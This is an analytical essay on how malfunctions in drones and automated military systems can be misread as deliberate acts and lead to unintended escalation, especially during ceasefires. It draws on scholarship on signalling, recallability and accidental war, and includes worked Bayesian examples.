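# Machine errors as a cause of unintended war: false signals in peacetime and drone strikes during ceasefires

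## What a machine error is and how it could lead to war

A machine error is an act of an automated or remotely operated system that its operators did not intend. Causes include broken parts, software faults, jamming, wrong settings, and lost links, where a drone loses its radio or satellite connection to its operator. Many such errors do no harm beyond the loss of the machine. Some involve another country, as when a drone strays over a border or a warning system shows missiles that nobody fired. These errors produce a false signal, which is an act or reading that misleads a state about another state's intentions. A government that believes the signal may respond with force.

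In *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas warns that systems which cope badly with unfamiliar conditions can malfunction and lead states to miscalculate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, know of no accidental war to date, but they point to crises and wars that escalated without anyone intending it. Scholars still disagree about whether wars start by accident at all.

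### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Escalation means that a conflict grows more violent or spreads. A paper on The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, adopts the strategist Richard Smoke's view that an act escalates a conflict when it crosses a limit that both sides had recognised. A small drone can cross such a limit as well as a bomber can, so the size of an act does not determine whether it escalates.

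Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways a state can escalate without wanting to. In accidental escalation, the state commits an escalatory act it did not intend because of a malfunction, a human error or incomplete control over its forces. For example, a border-patrol drone might lose its control link, head for a return point that a technician typed in wrongly, and crash into a barracks in the neighbouring country. In inadvertent escalation, the state acts on purpose but does not know that the act crosses a line the adversary has drawn.

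In 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, in what was probably a case of inadvertent escalation. According to The Forge, Iranian commanders expected the loss of an uncrewed aircraft to provoke little response. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States instead launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. Classifying the incident as inadvertent escalation depends on an outside inference about what the Iranians expected.

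Better engineering can reduce accidents, but it doesn't stop a commander from misjudging what the other side will tolerate. An accident can also lead to such a misjudgment. For example, one state's drone strays by accident, and the neighbour retaliates on purpose, unaware that the first state will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

### The two directions of a false signal

A machine error can send a false signal to an adversary, who sees a threat when a state's machine acts wrongly, as with the drone and the barracks. It can also send a false signal to the state itself, when the state's own sensor reports an attack that is not happening.

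The best-known false warning dates from 1983, when a Soviet satellite system showed five American intercontinental missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, later recalled that the system gave the alert its highest confidence rating, while he put the odds of a real attack at about even. He reported a malfunction to his superiors. By contrast, American crews of Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq in 2003, who had the final authority to fire, trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems and shot down two friendly aircraft. Army investigators, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, partly blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

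With an outward signal, the drone's owner knows, or can soon find out, that nobody ordered the flight, and the difficulty is convincing the other side. With an inward signal, the supposed attacker may not know there is anything to explain, so a telephone line between capitals helps only if the side that fears an attack makes the call.

A single incident can mislead both the side that fires and the side that is hit. In July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the crew of the USS Vincennes, working with the ship's automated Aegis combat system, mistook a civilian airliner for an attacking Iranian fighter. They fired despite conflicting data and killed all 290 people aboard. Washington insisted that the shooting was an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate, according to The Forge.

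### From error to war in five steps

A machine error can lead to war in five steps. The error occurs, someone notices it, and someone attributes it, which means judging who carried out the act and whether they meant to. Leaders then choose a response, and the other side responds in turn. Interrupting this sequence at any step is enough to prevent the war.

A machine error can occur even when no part is broken. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) adopts the Pentagon's definition of a failure, under which a system fails when it does not perform as its makers intended, whether because of coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, hacking or unforeseen battlefield situations. An accident is a failure that harms people. If a machine fails somewhere harmless, the chain of events that could lead to war can end there.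 Commanders can make this more likely by keeping routes away from a border, but they cannot eliminate errors. In 2007, a software malfunction disabled the navigation, fuel subsystems and some of the communications of eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line.

Much depends on who notices the error first. If the drone's own operators see it leave its route, they may be able to turn it back, or at least warn the neighbour before it arrives. If the neighbour's radar crew sees it first, the operators' explanation comes late and sounds like an excuse. Sometimes the drone comes down in the sea and nobody ever knows. Automation makes it harder for operators to notice errors, because people who only monitor a system are poor at catching rare faults. The Forge relies heavily on this finding.

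In July 2026 the Revolutionary Guards announced that they had attacked American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait with missiles and drones, according to Reuters' *Iran targets sites in Bahrain, Kuwait after wave of US strikes* (2026). That claim left little doubt about who was responsible. In November a drone attack in Kuwait killed two Italian defence workers, and Iran denied responsibility, as International Business Times' *Two Italian Defense Workers Killed In Kuwait Drone Attack. Iran Denies Responsibility* (2026) reports. A denial settles much less than a claim, since a guilty government would issue the same denial as an innocent one. Wreckage, flight data, or a prompt admission with enough detail to test can break the chain from error to war at this point, because the victim can check such evidence for itself.

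Leaders who believe that an attack was deliberate can still choose to protest, demand compensation or wait. They can also change their minds at a late stage, as Trump did when he cancelled the 2019 strike. There is some evidence that leaders show more restraint when drones are involved. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. But that finding is about attacks on drones, so it is not evidence of how leaders would respond to a stray drone that had killed their own citizens.

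In February 2018, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had flown in from Syria, then struck the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid. Israel then hit Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened. The Forge treats the drone flight as a risk Iran took deliberately, so this was not a machine error, but an error could set off the same sequence. An outside power can end such an exchange, and so can the state whose machine went wrong, if it accepts a limited retaliation. To do that, its leaders have to know that their own machine started the exchange.

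Invented figures show why the setting matters so much. Suppose an error has a one in five chance of getting past each of the four steps that follow it. Then one error in 625 gets past all four. If the chance at each step rises to one in two, one error in 16 does. A tense week may well raise the chance at all four steps at once, because radar crews are watching harder, officials expect the worst, and leaders on both sides find it harder to let an incident pass.

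### Who can stop a drone after launch

Operators who notice an error can act on it only if the drone still responds to them. UNIDIR describes autonomy in weapons as a spectrum from remote control through automated systems to fully autonomous ones. For drones, three levels of control cover most of the relevant cases.

A pilot on the ground steers a remotely controlled drone over a radio or satellite link and can break off an attack until shortly before impact. The link is the weak point. Engineers can encrypt it and program the drone to fly home when contact fails, but Horowitz and colleagues caution that such measures cannot always guarantee control. They cite the American RQ-170 stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011.

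In preset flight, a crew loads the route and the target's coordinates before launch, and the drone flies there by itself. Many one-way attack drones, which carry a warhead and destroy themselves on the target, work like this. If the drone has no receiver for new commands, no one can redirect it or call off the attack after launch.

With onboard target selection, software picks the target during the flight, so the crew may not know at launch what the weapon will hit. An operator may still have to approve the attack. This method suits loitering munitions, which are one-way attack drones that can wait over an area before they strike.

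These levels do not fully determine recallability, the possibility of stopping or turning back a weapon after launch. A preset drone with a working receiver can be recallable, while a remotely piloted one that has lost its link is not. A link also creates risks, because an enemy can jam it or use it to break into the system. Horowitz and colleagues note that cutting communications closes off some of those routes but removes the ability to recall the vehicle. Armies that face heavy jamming therefore have a sound military reason to buy drones that cannot be recalled, which cause the most difficulty when the fighting is supposed to stop.

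### What a ceasefire fixes, and why its first hours are exposed

A ceasefire, or truce, is an agreement or declaration to stop fighting from a stated time. Some serve only to let aid through safely and others form part of a whole peace process, as the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Negotiating ceasefires* (2011) points out, so their contents differ. A careful text specifies when, where and between whom the fighting stops, and which weapons and acts the ceasefire covers. The Public International Law & Policy Group's template, the *Ceasefire Drafter's Handbook*, has headings for most of these, and the United Nations' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022) also advises mediators to define the area and regulate forces and weapons.

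Gaps in any of the four can make a lawful act look like a breach, even without a machine error. When the United States and Iran declared a two-week truce in April 2026, Israel's prime minister said it did not cover Lebanon, and Israel kept attacking there. Iran, which had briefly reopened the Strait of Hormuz, closed it again. A separate truce for Lebanon began at midnight on 17 April, and the Lebanese Army reported violations within hours. *Israel Strikes Lebanon Less Than an Hour After Trump Says It's 'PROHIBITED'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the terms left Israel free to act in self-defence against "planned, imminent, or ongoing attacks". Under a clause that wide, both sides can cite the text while disagreeing about whether a drone strike is a violation.

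The first hours of a ceasefire carry a further risk, because an order to stop has to reach every unit and cannot by itself stop a weapon already in flight. In May 2026 Ukraine's president said that his forces had struck gas facilities in Russia's Orenburg region, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine's borders, according to Reuters' *Russian attacks in Dnipropetrovsk region kill six after ceasefire expires, officials say* (2026). A propeller-driven drone travelling at about 180 kilometres an hour would need over eight hours to fly that far. The risk grows with the number of drones in the air. Naharnet's *Ukraine fires nearly 1,200 drones at Russia* (2026) reports that Ukraine fired almost 1,200 drones in a single night in November 2026, while peace talks were under way. If all of them had been in the air when an order to stop came, a recall that worked on 99% of them would have left about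 twelve still flying.

Horowitz and colleagues saw the same difficulty in Status-6, a Russian nuclear torpedo that would take some 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York. If Moscow could not recall it, diplomats would be trying to end a war while a nuclear strike was already on its way. This can happen without any part failing. UNIDIR counts harm "at a time or place not intended" as an accident, and its listed causes of failure include a change, after launch, in the context for using lethal force. A drone that hits its assigned target an hour into a truce fits that description.

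To the country it hits, such a drone looks like any other attack. On 8 April 2026, hours after the United States and Iran announced a truce, Kuwait said that it had dealt with 28 Iranian drones since eight that morning, and that some had damaged oil, power and water plants. Iran's armed forces did not claim the attack. The drones may have been launched before the ceasefire order, by a unit that had not received it, or as a deliberate strike; the account in Shafaq News' *Fragile truce* (2026) is consistent with all three. The United States and Iran signed an interim deal in June, but it collapsed in July, according to *US says military personnel killed in Jordan as Iran's leader issues warning* (Ljunggren and Alashray, 2026).

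### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers every step from a machine error to war. Theorists can work out when a government could reasonably mistake an error for a deliberate act, but not how often errors happen. Accident investigators can use wreckage and flight data to establish why a machine failed, but they usually don't study what happened next. Peacetime incidents show how governments have actually decided under pressure, though only in the cases that became public. Ceasefire incidents come closest to an error causing a war, but they are the hardest to interpret because most drone strikes during truces are deliberate or have a disputed cause.

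Statistics on many ceasefires can show which terms are associated with a longer peace, but they seldom record whether a given violation was a mistake. In an experiment, unlike in a historical study, the researcher can choose the error and vary it, but the participants know that nobody will die. Agreements between states, including confidence-building measures (steps by which states show each other what they are doing, or agree how to handle incidents), are evidence of what governments have been willing to promise, but they don't show whether governments would keep those promises when a drone goes astray.

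## Theory: when an error is read as intent

Governments cannot observe each other's intentions, so they infer them from each other's actions. In political science, a signal is an act by which one state shows another what it intends to do. Signals can be misread even when every machine works. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) gives two examples. A government that evacuates civilians out of prudence may seem to be moving toward war, and one that holds back mobile weapons to keep a crisis calm may seem to be abandoning an ally. The other side will also interpret an act caused by a machine error, even though nobody meant it as a signal. People have an evolved tendency to assume intention where none exists, according to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*.

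### Why costly acts count for more than words

A government that plans an attack can announce that it wants peace as easily as one that doesn't, so the announcement hardly helps anyone tell them apart. An act helps more if it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would be unwilling to make. The political scientist James Fearon set out much of the reasoning in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting destroys lives and money on both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to war. States can fail to reach that settlement because each knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has a motive to exaggerate them. Fearon did not think that loose references to miscalculation explained war.

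A state can send a signal that is expensive up front, such as mobilising troops. It can also tie its hands by making it hard to back down later. Small American garrisons in allied countries could not stop a mass invasion, but "bluntly, they can die", as the economist Thomas Schelling put it (quoted in Leys 2018, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*). They tie Washington's hands because a president could hardly ignore their deaths.

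Drones don't fit this scheme well. Sterbenz and Trager argue in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that autonomous weapons let states use force with far fewer casualties, less spending and less political damage. If so, sending one is weak evidence of resolve, since a state that isn't ready for war can send one too. Leys imagines robot sentries replacing American soldiers on the border between the two Koreas. Even if the robots defended it equally well, South Korea's leaders would have less reason to trust the American commitment.

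By the same reasoning, governments ought to be slow to read a decision for war into a single drone strike. In signalling theory, the weight of an act depends on what the sender gives up or risks by it, so a strike with a cheap drone is weak evidence of a plan. But people in the country it hits will judge it by the harm it did, and if it kills twenty conscripts in their barracks, they will have a strong reason to be angry.

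Schelling also observed that a threat works only with an assurance, because the other side has to believe it will be spared if it gives way. A ceasefire consists largely of assurances. Each side stops fighting because it expects the other to stop, and a stray strike weakens that expectation, especially if the state that sent the drone cannot promise that no more will follow.

### Order, default setting or fault

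When a soldier fires across a ceasefire line, the other side asks who gave the order. When an automated weapon fires, an order, a default setting or a malfunction can cause the same damage. A default setting is a rule that engineers or planners wrote earlier, perhaps for a different situation. A malfunction can occur in a part, a program or a communications link.

As a vessel operates more autonomously, its behaviour becomes easier to trace to its programming, but it becomes harder to tell whether anyone intended a particular action. Jonathan Panter, a political scientist and former US Navy officer, calls this the autonomy/intent paradox in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* (2023), an article for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC).

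A strike caused by a default setting is hard to classify as error or intent. Suppose a drone is set by default to attack any radar that tracks it. On the first night of a truce, a crew in the neighbouring country switches on its radar to check that the sky is empty, and the drone attacks. The drone did not malfunction and nobody ordered the strike, but the neighbour can still fairly ask why no one changed the setting before the truce began.

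Even the owners may not know what caused an incident. Panter points out that a crewless ship can stay at sea for long periods with nobody on board to examine a fault, whereas a flying drone returns to base within hours. Until someone inspects the ship, its owners may be unable to tell a worn component from a hostile hack. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, has raised the idea of a recorder for autonomous weapons, similar to an aircraft's black box. Leys doubts that a report after the event would help much once the malfunction had led to fighting. A one-way attack drone will also often destroy its recorder along with itself.

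Two automated systems can also interact in ways that neither side's engineers foresaw. Leys compares them to the trading programs that critics blame for flash crashes on Wall Street, in which each program sells in response to the other's sales until prices collapse, faster than a human can follow. He argues that armies can't solve this by making their weapons fully predictable, because an enemy with a more adaptable machine would exploit that predictability. A commander can therefore better predict how soldiers will apply the rules of engagement than how an autonomous weapon will.

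In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) hypothesizes that uncrewed vessels that can switch between civilian and military tasks fit poorly into maritime law, and that this poor fit may contribute to unpredictable escalation. This is still a hypothesis, but a reasonable one, because two navies that disagree about a drone boat's legal status will probably also disagree about whether it has broken a rule.

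### Leys's imagined crises

There is little history of autonomous weapons in crises, so Leys built five scenarios from real incidents and from systems that armies had deployed or prototyped. He describes the scenarios as illustrative rather than predictive.

In one of Leys's scenarios, an American fighter and its four autonomous escorts fly through airspace that China claims. A Chinese drone comes so close that an escort's software classifies the drone as a threat to the fighter. The escort is too near to fire, so it rams the drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and both increase their uncrewed patrols, but nobody has died. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make this kind of crisis more likely but less dangerous.

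In another scenario, a Russian air defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkish airspace, with prominent politicians on board. Russia blames the automated targeting system, a claim no one can check. Turkey demands that its ally the United States take military action. Washington does not want to fight Russia, and the claim of a malfunction gives it a reason to call for international inspections of the battery instead. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb", Leys writes. He adds that leaders may still hold the weapon's owner responsible and feel they must retaliate to keep their credibility.

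Claiming an accident here gives leaders a way out of a crisis without looking weak. Whether the claim is true hardly matters as long as the stronger party wants to believe it, so the same claim would achieve little with a government looking for a reason to fight.

Leys's last scenario takes place during a ceasefire. The United States and China have fought in the South China Sea after an American drone fired first on an automated Chinese radar. Both machines were lost, along with the logs that might have explained the clash. Before the two sides destroy much of each other's satellite network, the United States sends out a handful of stealthy autonomous submersibles with orders to sink Chinese warships. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a truce. One of the submersibles, which hasn't received word of the truce, sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials admit that they can't call off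 the others until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

The talks end because Beijing has no assurance that its ships will be safe the next day. Even if it accepted that nobody ordered the attack, it might see no point in negotiating while its ships remained targets. Leys contrasts the submersibles with the Japanese soldiers who went on fighting on Pacific islands after 1945. Those soldiers were too weak to matter, so Japan could credibly promise peace without being able to reach them. In a longer law-journal note, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, he names the difficulty after the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815, two weeks after diplomats had signed a peace treaty in Ghent.

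Leys wrote China's reaction into the story, so the scenario isn't evidence of how likely such a reaction is. It does describe a mechanism by which a truce can fail even when everyone understands exactly what happened.

### Recall as a signal

The ability to recall a weapon helps a state correct mistakes, but it can also weaken the state's threats. Panter applies Schelling's idea of tied hands to ships. A state could send vessels it cannot recall through a blockade and dare the other side to fire first. Only the blockading navy could then avoid a clash. Vessels with remote operators would make a weaker threat, because their owner could still order them home. The two kinds may look identical from a warship. The owner therefore has a reason to lie, since it can gain the bargaining advantage by claiming that a vessel is beyond recall while secretly keeping a way to stop it.

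The appeal of such a commitment goes back to Schelling's "little black box", a device that would respond to an attack automatically. According to a War on the Rocks article on his ideas, the more automatic the response is, the less reason an enemy has to test the owner's nerve. The danger is that the device might react to something other than an attack. Leys considers robots on the Korean border that would strike the North if enough troops crossed, and would cut off contact with their own commanders at that moment so nobody could change the decision. A computer glitch or a large exercise could set them off.

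During a crisis a state gains by seeming unable to stop its weapons, but in a truce it needs the other side to believe that it can. It can demonstrate this by turning drones round in view of the neighbour's radar. It is much harder to prove that a drone could not be recalled, so a government that says "we could not stop it" is asking the neighbour to trust it. The ability to recall a weapon gives operators a chance to prevent harm, but it also gives the victim a reason to blame them if they fail. If the neighbour knows that the drone had a working receiver, it may suspect that the operators noticed the error and let the drone continue.

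Panter also identifies a problem of moral hazard, in which people take more risks when they expect to suffer less if things go wrong. Experiments suggest that leaders respond with restraint when someone shoots down their drones. If naval commanders count on this restraint, they may send uncrewed vessels closer to a rival's coast than they would a crewed ship, and the rival may take the approach as preparation for an attack.

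### How far one strike should change a government's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how strongly a strike suggests intent. The figures that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its neighbour means to break a truce. If the neighbour does mean to, the chance of a drone strike in the first week is 0.9. If it does not, an error may still produce a strike, with a chance of 0.1. Then a drone strikes. The chance of a deliberate strike was 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the chance of a mistaken one was 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The probability that the neighbour means to break the truce is the first figure as a share of the total:

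0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32

One strike has raised the suspicion that the neighbour is acting on a plan from 5% to 32%, but a mistake is still about twice as likely.

A second, independent strike raises the probability that the neighbour wants to break the truce to 81%. Each strike is nine times as likely from a neighbour with that aim as from one without it, so each multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:19 to 9:19 and then to 81:19.

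Now suppose the neighbour has better drones, with an error rate of 0.01. The chance of a mistaken strike falls to 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and one strike raises the suspicion to 83%. Reliable machines err less often, but each error is more damning. The result also depends heavily on how much suspicion there was to begin with:

| Suspicion before any strike | One strike, error rate 0.1 | Two independent strikes, error rate 0.1 | One strike, error rate 0.01 |
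|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99% |

How many mistaken strikes it takes to convince a government that the other side has broken a truce depends on how likely it thought the truce was to fail. One strike is enough if both governments put the chance of failure at 50% when the truce began, but even two leave them unsure if they put it at 1%.

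Several strikes are stronger evidence of intent than one only if they are independent. Ten drones from one batch, with the same wrong date in their software, can all strike on the same night. Their strikes amount to one piece of evidence, but a victim that doesn't know about the shared fault will count ten and feel certain that they were deliberate. Investigators who can establish a common cause early may therefore do more to preserve a truce than an apology would.

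The victim judges whether a strike was deliberate using the error rate it believes the weapon has, which may be far from the true one. Arms makers and generals like to advertise their weapons' precision. A state that has spent years praising the accuracy of its drones will struggle to persuade anyone that one of them hit a power station by mistake.

A known error rate also gives deliberate violators an excuse. A government that wants to probe a truce can strike rarely and blame a malfunction each time. Suppose such a government has a 0.2 probability of striking in a given week, compared with 0.1 for a government that strikes only by error. One strike then raises the victim's suspicion of deliberate violation from 5% to just under 10%. The victim would need many weeks of records to tell whether the strikes were deliberate.

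A denial leaves these odds unchanged, but a government can shift them by releasing evidence that a guilty one would rather withhold. If an innocent state would hand over its flight logs with a probability of 0.8 and a guilty one with a probability of 0.2, receiving the logs after one strike cuts suspicion from 32% to 11%. With the original figures, a week without any strike also lowers suspicion, from 5% to about 0.6%, because a neighbour intent on breaking the truce would probably have done so by then. An error on the first day therefore leaves more suspicion than the same error after a quiet month.

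### Why a tense period makes errors look deliberate

A real government's starting suspicion is not fixed at 5%. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, models why suspicion rises in a crisis and why leaders then handle evidence badly. He takes the model's three causes from Barry Posen's book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), on how a conventional war could turn nuclear without either side wanting it, and asks how artificial intelligence affects each.

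Posen's first cause is the security dilemma. A state arms itself for defence, its rival can't be sure of the purpose and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. New weapons make this worse when nobody can tell whether they are for attack or defence. In the example above, the security dilemma raises suspicion before any drone goes astray.

Johnson argues that the "fog of war", the confusion that surrounds any fighting, makes forces harder to control, defensive moves harder to recognise, and a surprise attack easier to fear. Leaders now have more information than their Cold War predecessors, but much of it is unverified and arrives quickly, so they fall back on mental shortcuts. After a terrorist attack in Jammu and Kashmir in 2019, false and doctored images spread on social media during a heated Indian election and fed public calls to retaliate against Pakistan. In Johnson's account, this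 disinformation helped bring the two nuclear powers close to conflict.

The remaining cause is an offensive military doctrine, which rewards the side that strikes early. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts worry that American AI-guided missiles could leave Chinese commanders less time to respond. Officers who fear losing their weapons in the first minutes cannot delay their response to see whether a second strike follows or whether the neighbour hands over its flight logs.

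Johnson also draws on prospect theory, the finding in psychology that people take greater risks to recover a loss than to make a gain. He applies it to leaders whose territory or regime is at stake. The theory also seems to fit a government that has just lost soldiers to a stray drone.

He acknowledges that the categories overlap. A third party might hack one state's nuclear command system and make the intrusion look like the work of a rival. The victim would then escalate on purpose in response to something its rival had not done, a pattern known as catalytic escalation. He also thinks better early-warning software could reduce false alarms and give a nervous government a more accurate picture of its rival's movements.

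The model has clear limits. Johnson wrote it for nuclear-armed rivals in a conventional war, and more for deliberate acts that cross an unseen line than for malfunctions. He concedes that the effect of the new disinformation techniques in a nuclear crisis is untested. The model is most useful here for explaining when a government would misread an error, but it does not estimate how often that would happen.

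### Can a war start by accident?

Scholars who study complex machinery find it plausible that an error could lead to war. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can make things worse, since they add parts that interact. Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many more near-accidents than the official safety record had suggested.

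Paul Scharre applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He compared their risks with those of weapons that keep a human in the loop, leaving aside whether autonomous weapons could obey the law. A person who sees a weapon hit the wrong target can stop firing, but an autonomous weapon can repeat its mistake until someone regains control or it runs out of ammunition. Every copy of the weapon may also share the flaw.

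The main danger discussed in Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) is speed. The paper draws on Cold War experience to argue that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable, because opposing systems could react to each other before people had time to intervene. CNAS's *When ‘Killer Robots’ Declare War* (2015) opens with an example of automated systems reacting to each other that was harmless because customers could decline to buy the product. In April 2011, the price of a textbook on fly genetics reached $23.6 million on Amazon because two sellers' programs kept setting prices based on each other's. Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace* relays an estimate that, in some systems, the time from detecting a target to attacking it has fallen from nearly a day to as little as five seconds.

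Armies have their own incentive to keep people in the chain of decisions, however. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* favours a ban on autonomous weapons, yet it notes that armies fear machines killing friendly troops at high speed.

A nuclear power can't credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it. But Schelling argued that it can take a step that creates some risk of a war neither side controls, and leave the rival to decide whether to accept that risk. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It works only if crises can get out of control. Yet in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) he called for nuclear forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to fire at the first alarm. Such forces would not prevent accidents, but they would give leaders time to find out what had happened before they acted.

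Historians have been more skeptical that accidents cause wars. Geoffrey Blainey examined nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth for *The Causes of War*, and found it difficult to name one that had been accidental. He concluded that leaders went to war because they were optimistic about what they could gain. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) apply his findings to Taiwan in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*. They recall that an American warplane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and that a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. People died in both incidents, but neither brought a serious possibility of war. Pottinger and Turpin believe a mishap can serve as a pretext for a war but not as its cause, and they argue that Washington's fear of accidents encourages Beijing to stage dangerous encounters. Because they are arguing for a policy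 of deterring China, they have an interest in playing down the risk of accidents.

In September 1931 Japanese officers seized the Chinese city of Mukden without permission from Tokyo, and the army went on to take the rest of Manchuria. Blainey counts this as a rare case of commanders acting without orders, but denies that it was an accident, since the officers knew what they were doing.

The First World War used to be the standard example of a war that nobody chose. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, reports that modern research traces the war to deliberate decisions, and he criticises theories of deterrence and bargaining for still relying on the idea of accidental war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that statesmen in 1914 understood what mobilisation would lead to. In a later exchange on H-Diplo, he accepts the standard view that the First World War was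 a preventive war, one a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. His critics there find his essay interesting but flawed.

Dan Reiter's 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, finds only three pre-emptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In a pre-emptive war, a state attacks because it believes that its rival is about to attack, so these wars should be the most common kind if fear and haste cause war. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon and classes between 19% and 33% of them as pre-emptive or preventive. After 1945, the share was between 30% and 39%. Much of the gap between the two counts comes from including preventive wars, which leaders have time to plan. A false signal would matter far more in a pre-emptive war, so Reiter's figure is more relevant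 here.

Bargaining theory suggests why pre-emptive wars are rare. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each at least 40. If striking first gains a state an extra 5, each can expect 45 by attacking, and the acceptable divisions shrink to those that give each side between 45 and 55. The range closes only when the advantage reaches 10. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues more generally that advantages of that size are uncommon, but that smaller ones still narrow the room for a deal and so can contribute to other kinds of war.

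### How well the case against accidental war holds up

One weakness is the small number of cases. Even if none of 79 wars began by accident, the true share could be as high as about 4%, by a common statistical rule of thumb. All 79 also took place under older conditions. Al Majalla reports that recorded drone attacks rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, many of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Even if only one in a thousand hit an unintended target, there would be over forty such errors a year.

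Survivorship bias is a subtler problem, because historians of the causes of war start from a list of wars, which leaves out false alarms that only briefly frightened a government. The Cold War produced several such alarms. If one had led to a nuclear exchange, few historians might have survived to record it. But the incidents that came to nothing also support Blainey's view, because each gave leaders an excuse to fight and they didn't take it. Belgrade in 1999 is good evidence that a mistaken attack will probably not start a war between two countries that are at peace and don't want one, but it is much weaker evidence about two armies that were shelling each other the week before.

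The most serious objection concerns the meaning of "accidental". If an accidental war is one that nobody decided to fight, there are almost none, because somebody always gives the order to retaliate. Blainey's conclusion is then close to true by definition. But an accident can still influence the decision to fight. Suppose a leader will resume fighting only if the neighbour is more likely than not to be breaking the truce. In the example with reliable drones, one stray strike raises the leader's estimate of that probability from 5% to 83%. If the cabinet then weighs the evidence and votes for war, a historian would rightly record a deliberate choice, but the vote would not have happened without the error.

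Separating a pretext from a cause requires knowing what the leaders would have done without the accident. Pottinger and Turpin are right if the leaders would have found another excuse within a month, but the accident was a cause if they would otherwise have kept the peace. Historians have not settled that question for 1914. One chapter of Goertz and Levy (2005), *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, examines the role of chance and catalysts in starting the war, while another treats the war as unavoidable. Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, suggests that the difficulty is permanent. If states could see in advance what would tip them into war, they would bargain to avoid it, so whatever does tip them must be something neither they nor later researchers could have predicted.

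The dispute is mostly about how wars begin in peacetime. During a ceasefire, the leaders have already decided once that the war was worth fighting, and their forces are still in place, so less has to change for them to decide it again. Blainey's emphasis on optimism suggests that a truce is most at risk if one side believes it was winning when the truce began. Its leaders may need very little persuading that the other side has broken the truce. If both sides stopped because they were exhausted, a stray drone gives neither a new reason to expect victory.

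## Failure investigations: why drones go wrong and what engineering can limit

The more often drones go wrong, the more often governments have to judge stray strikes. The best evidence on why drones fail comes from accident investigations. Most of the well-documented investigations are American and concern expensive equipment that trained crews maintain with care. They are useful for identifying the kinds of failure a drone can suffer, but a poor guide to how often cheap one-way attack drones fail in a war.

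### Lost links and false positions

In August 2011 a controller at Beale Air Force Base in California lost every data link with a Global Hawk drone that was relaying communications over Afghanistan. The controller followed the correct procedures but could not regain contact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash*. Radar showed the aircraft flying on by itself until ordinary turbulence threw it out of control, and it fell from 51,000 feet onto uninhabited ground. Investigators could not determine a clear cause. If it had fallen on a town in a neighbouring country, Washington could have said little more than that it had lost contact.

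A drone that has lost contact with its operator may still be able to work out where it is. Satellite navigation depends on very faint signals from space, which a jammer can drown in noise. A spoofer instead broadcasts imitation signals that give the drone a false position. Software can usually detect the loss of a signal and switch to another method. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, an interviewee describes a drone that recognises features such as crossroads, corrects its position, and then either returns home or flies on through the jammed area. If an imitation signal is good enough, the software may not detect it, and the drone will keep navigating by the false position and fly toward the wrong place.

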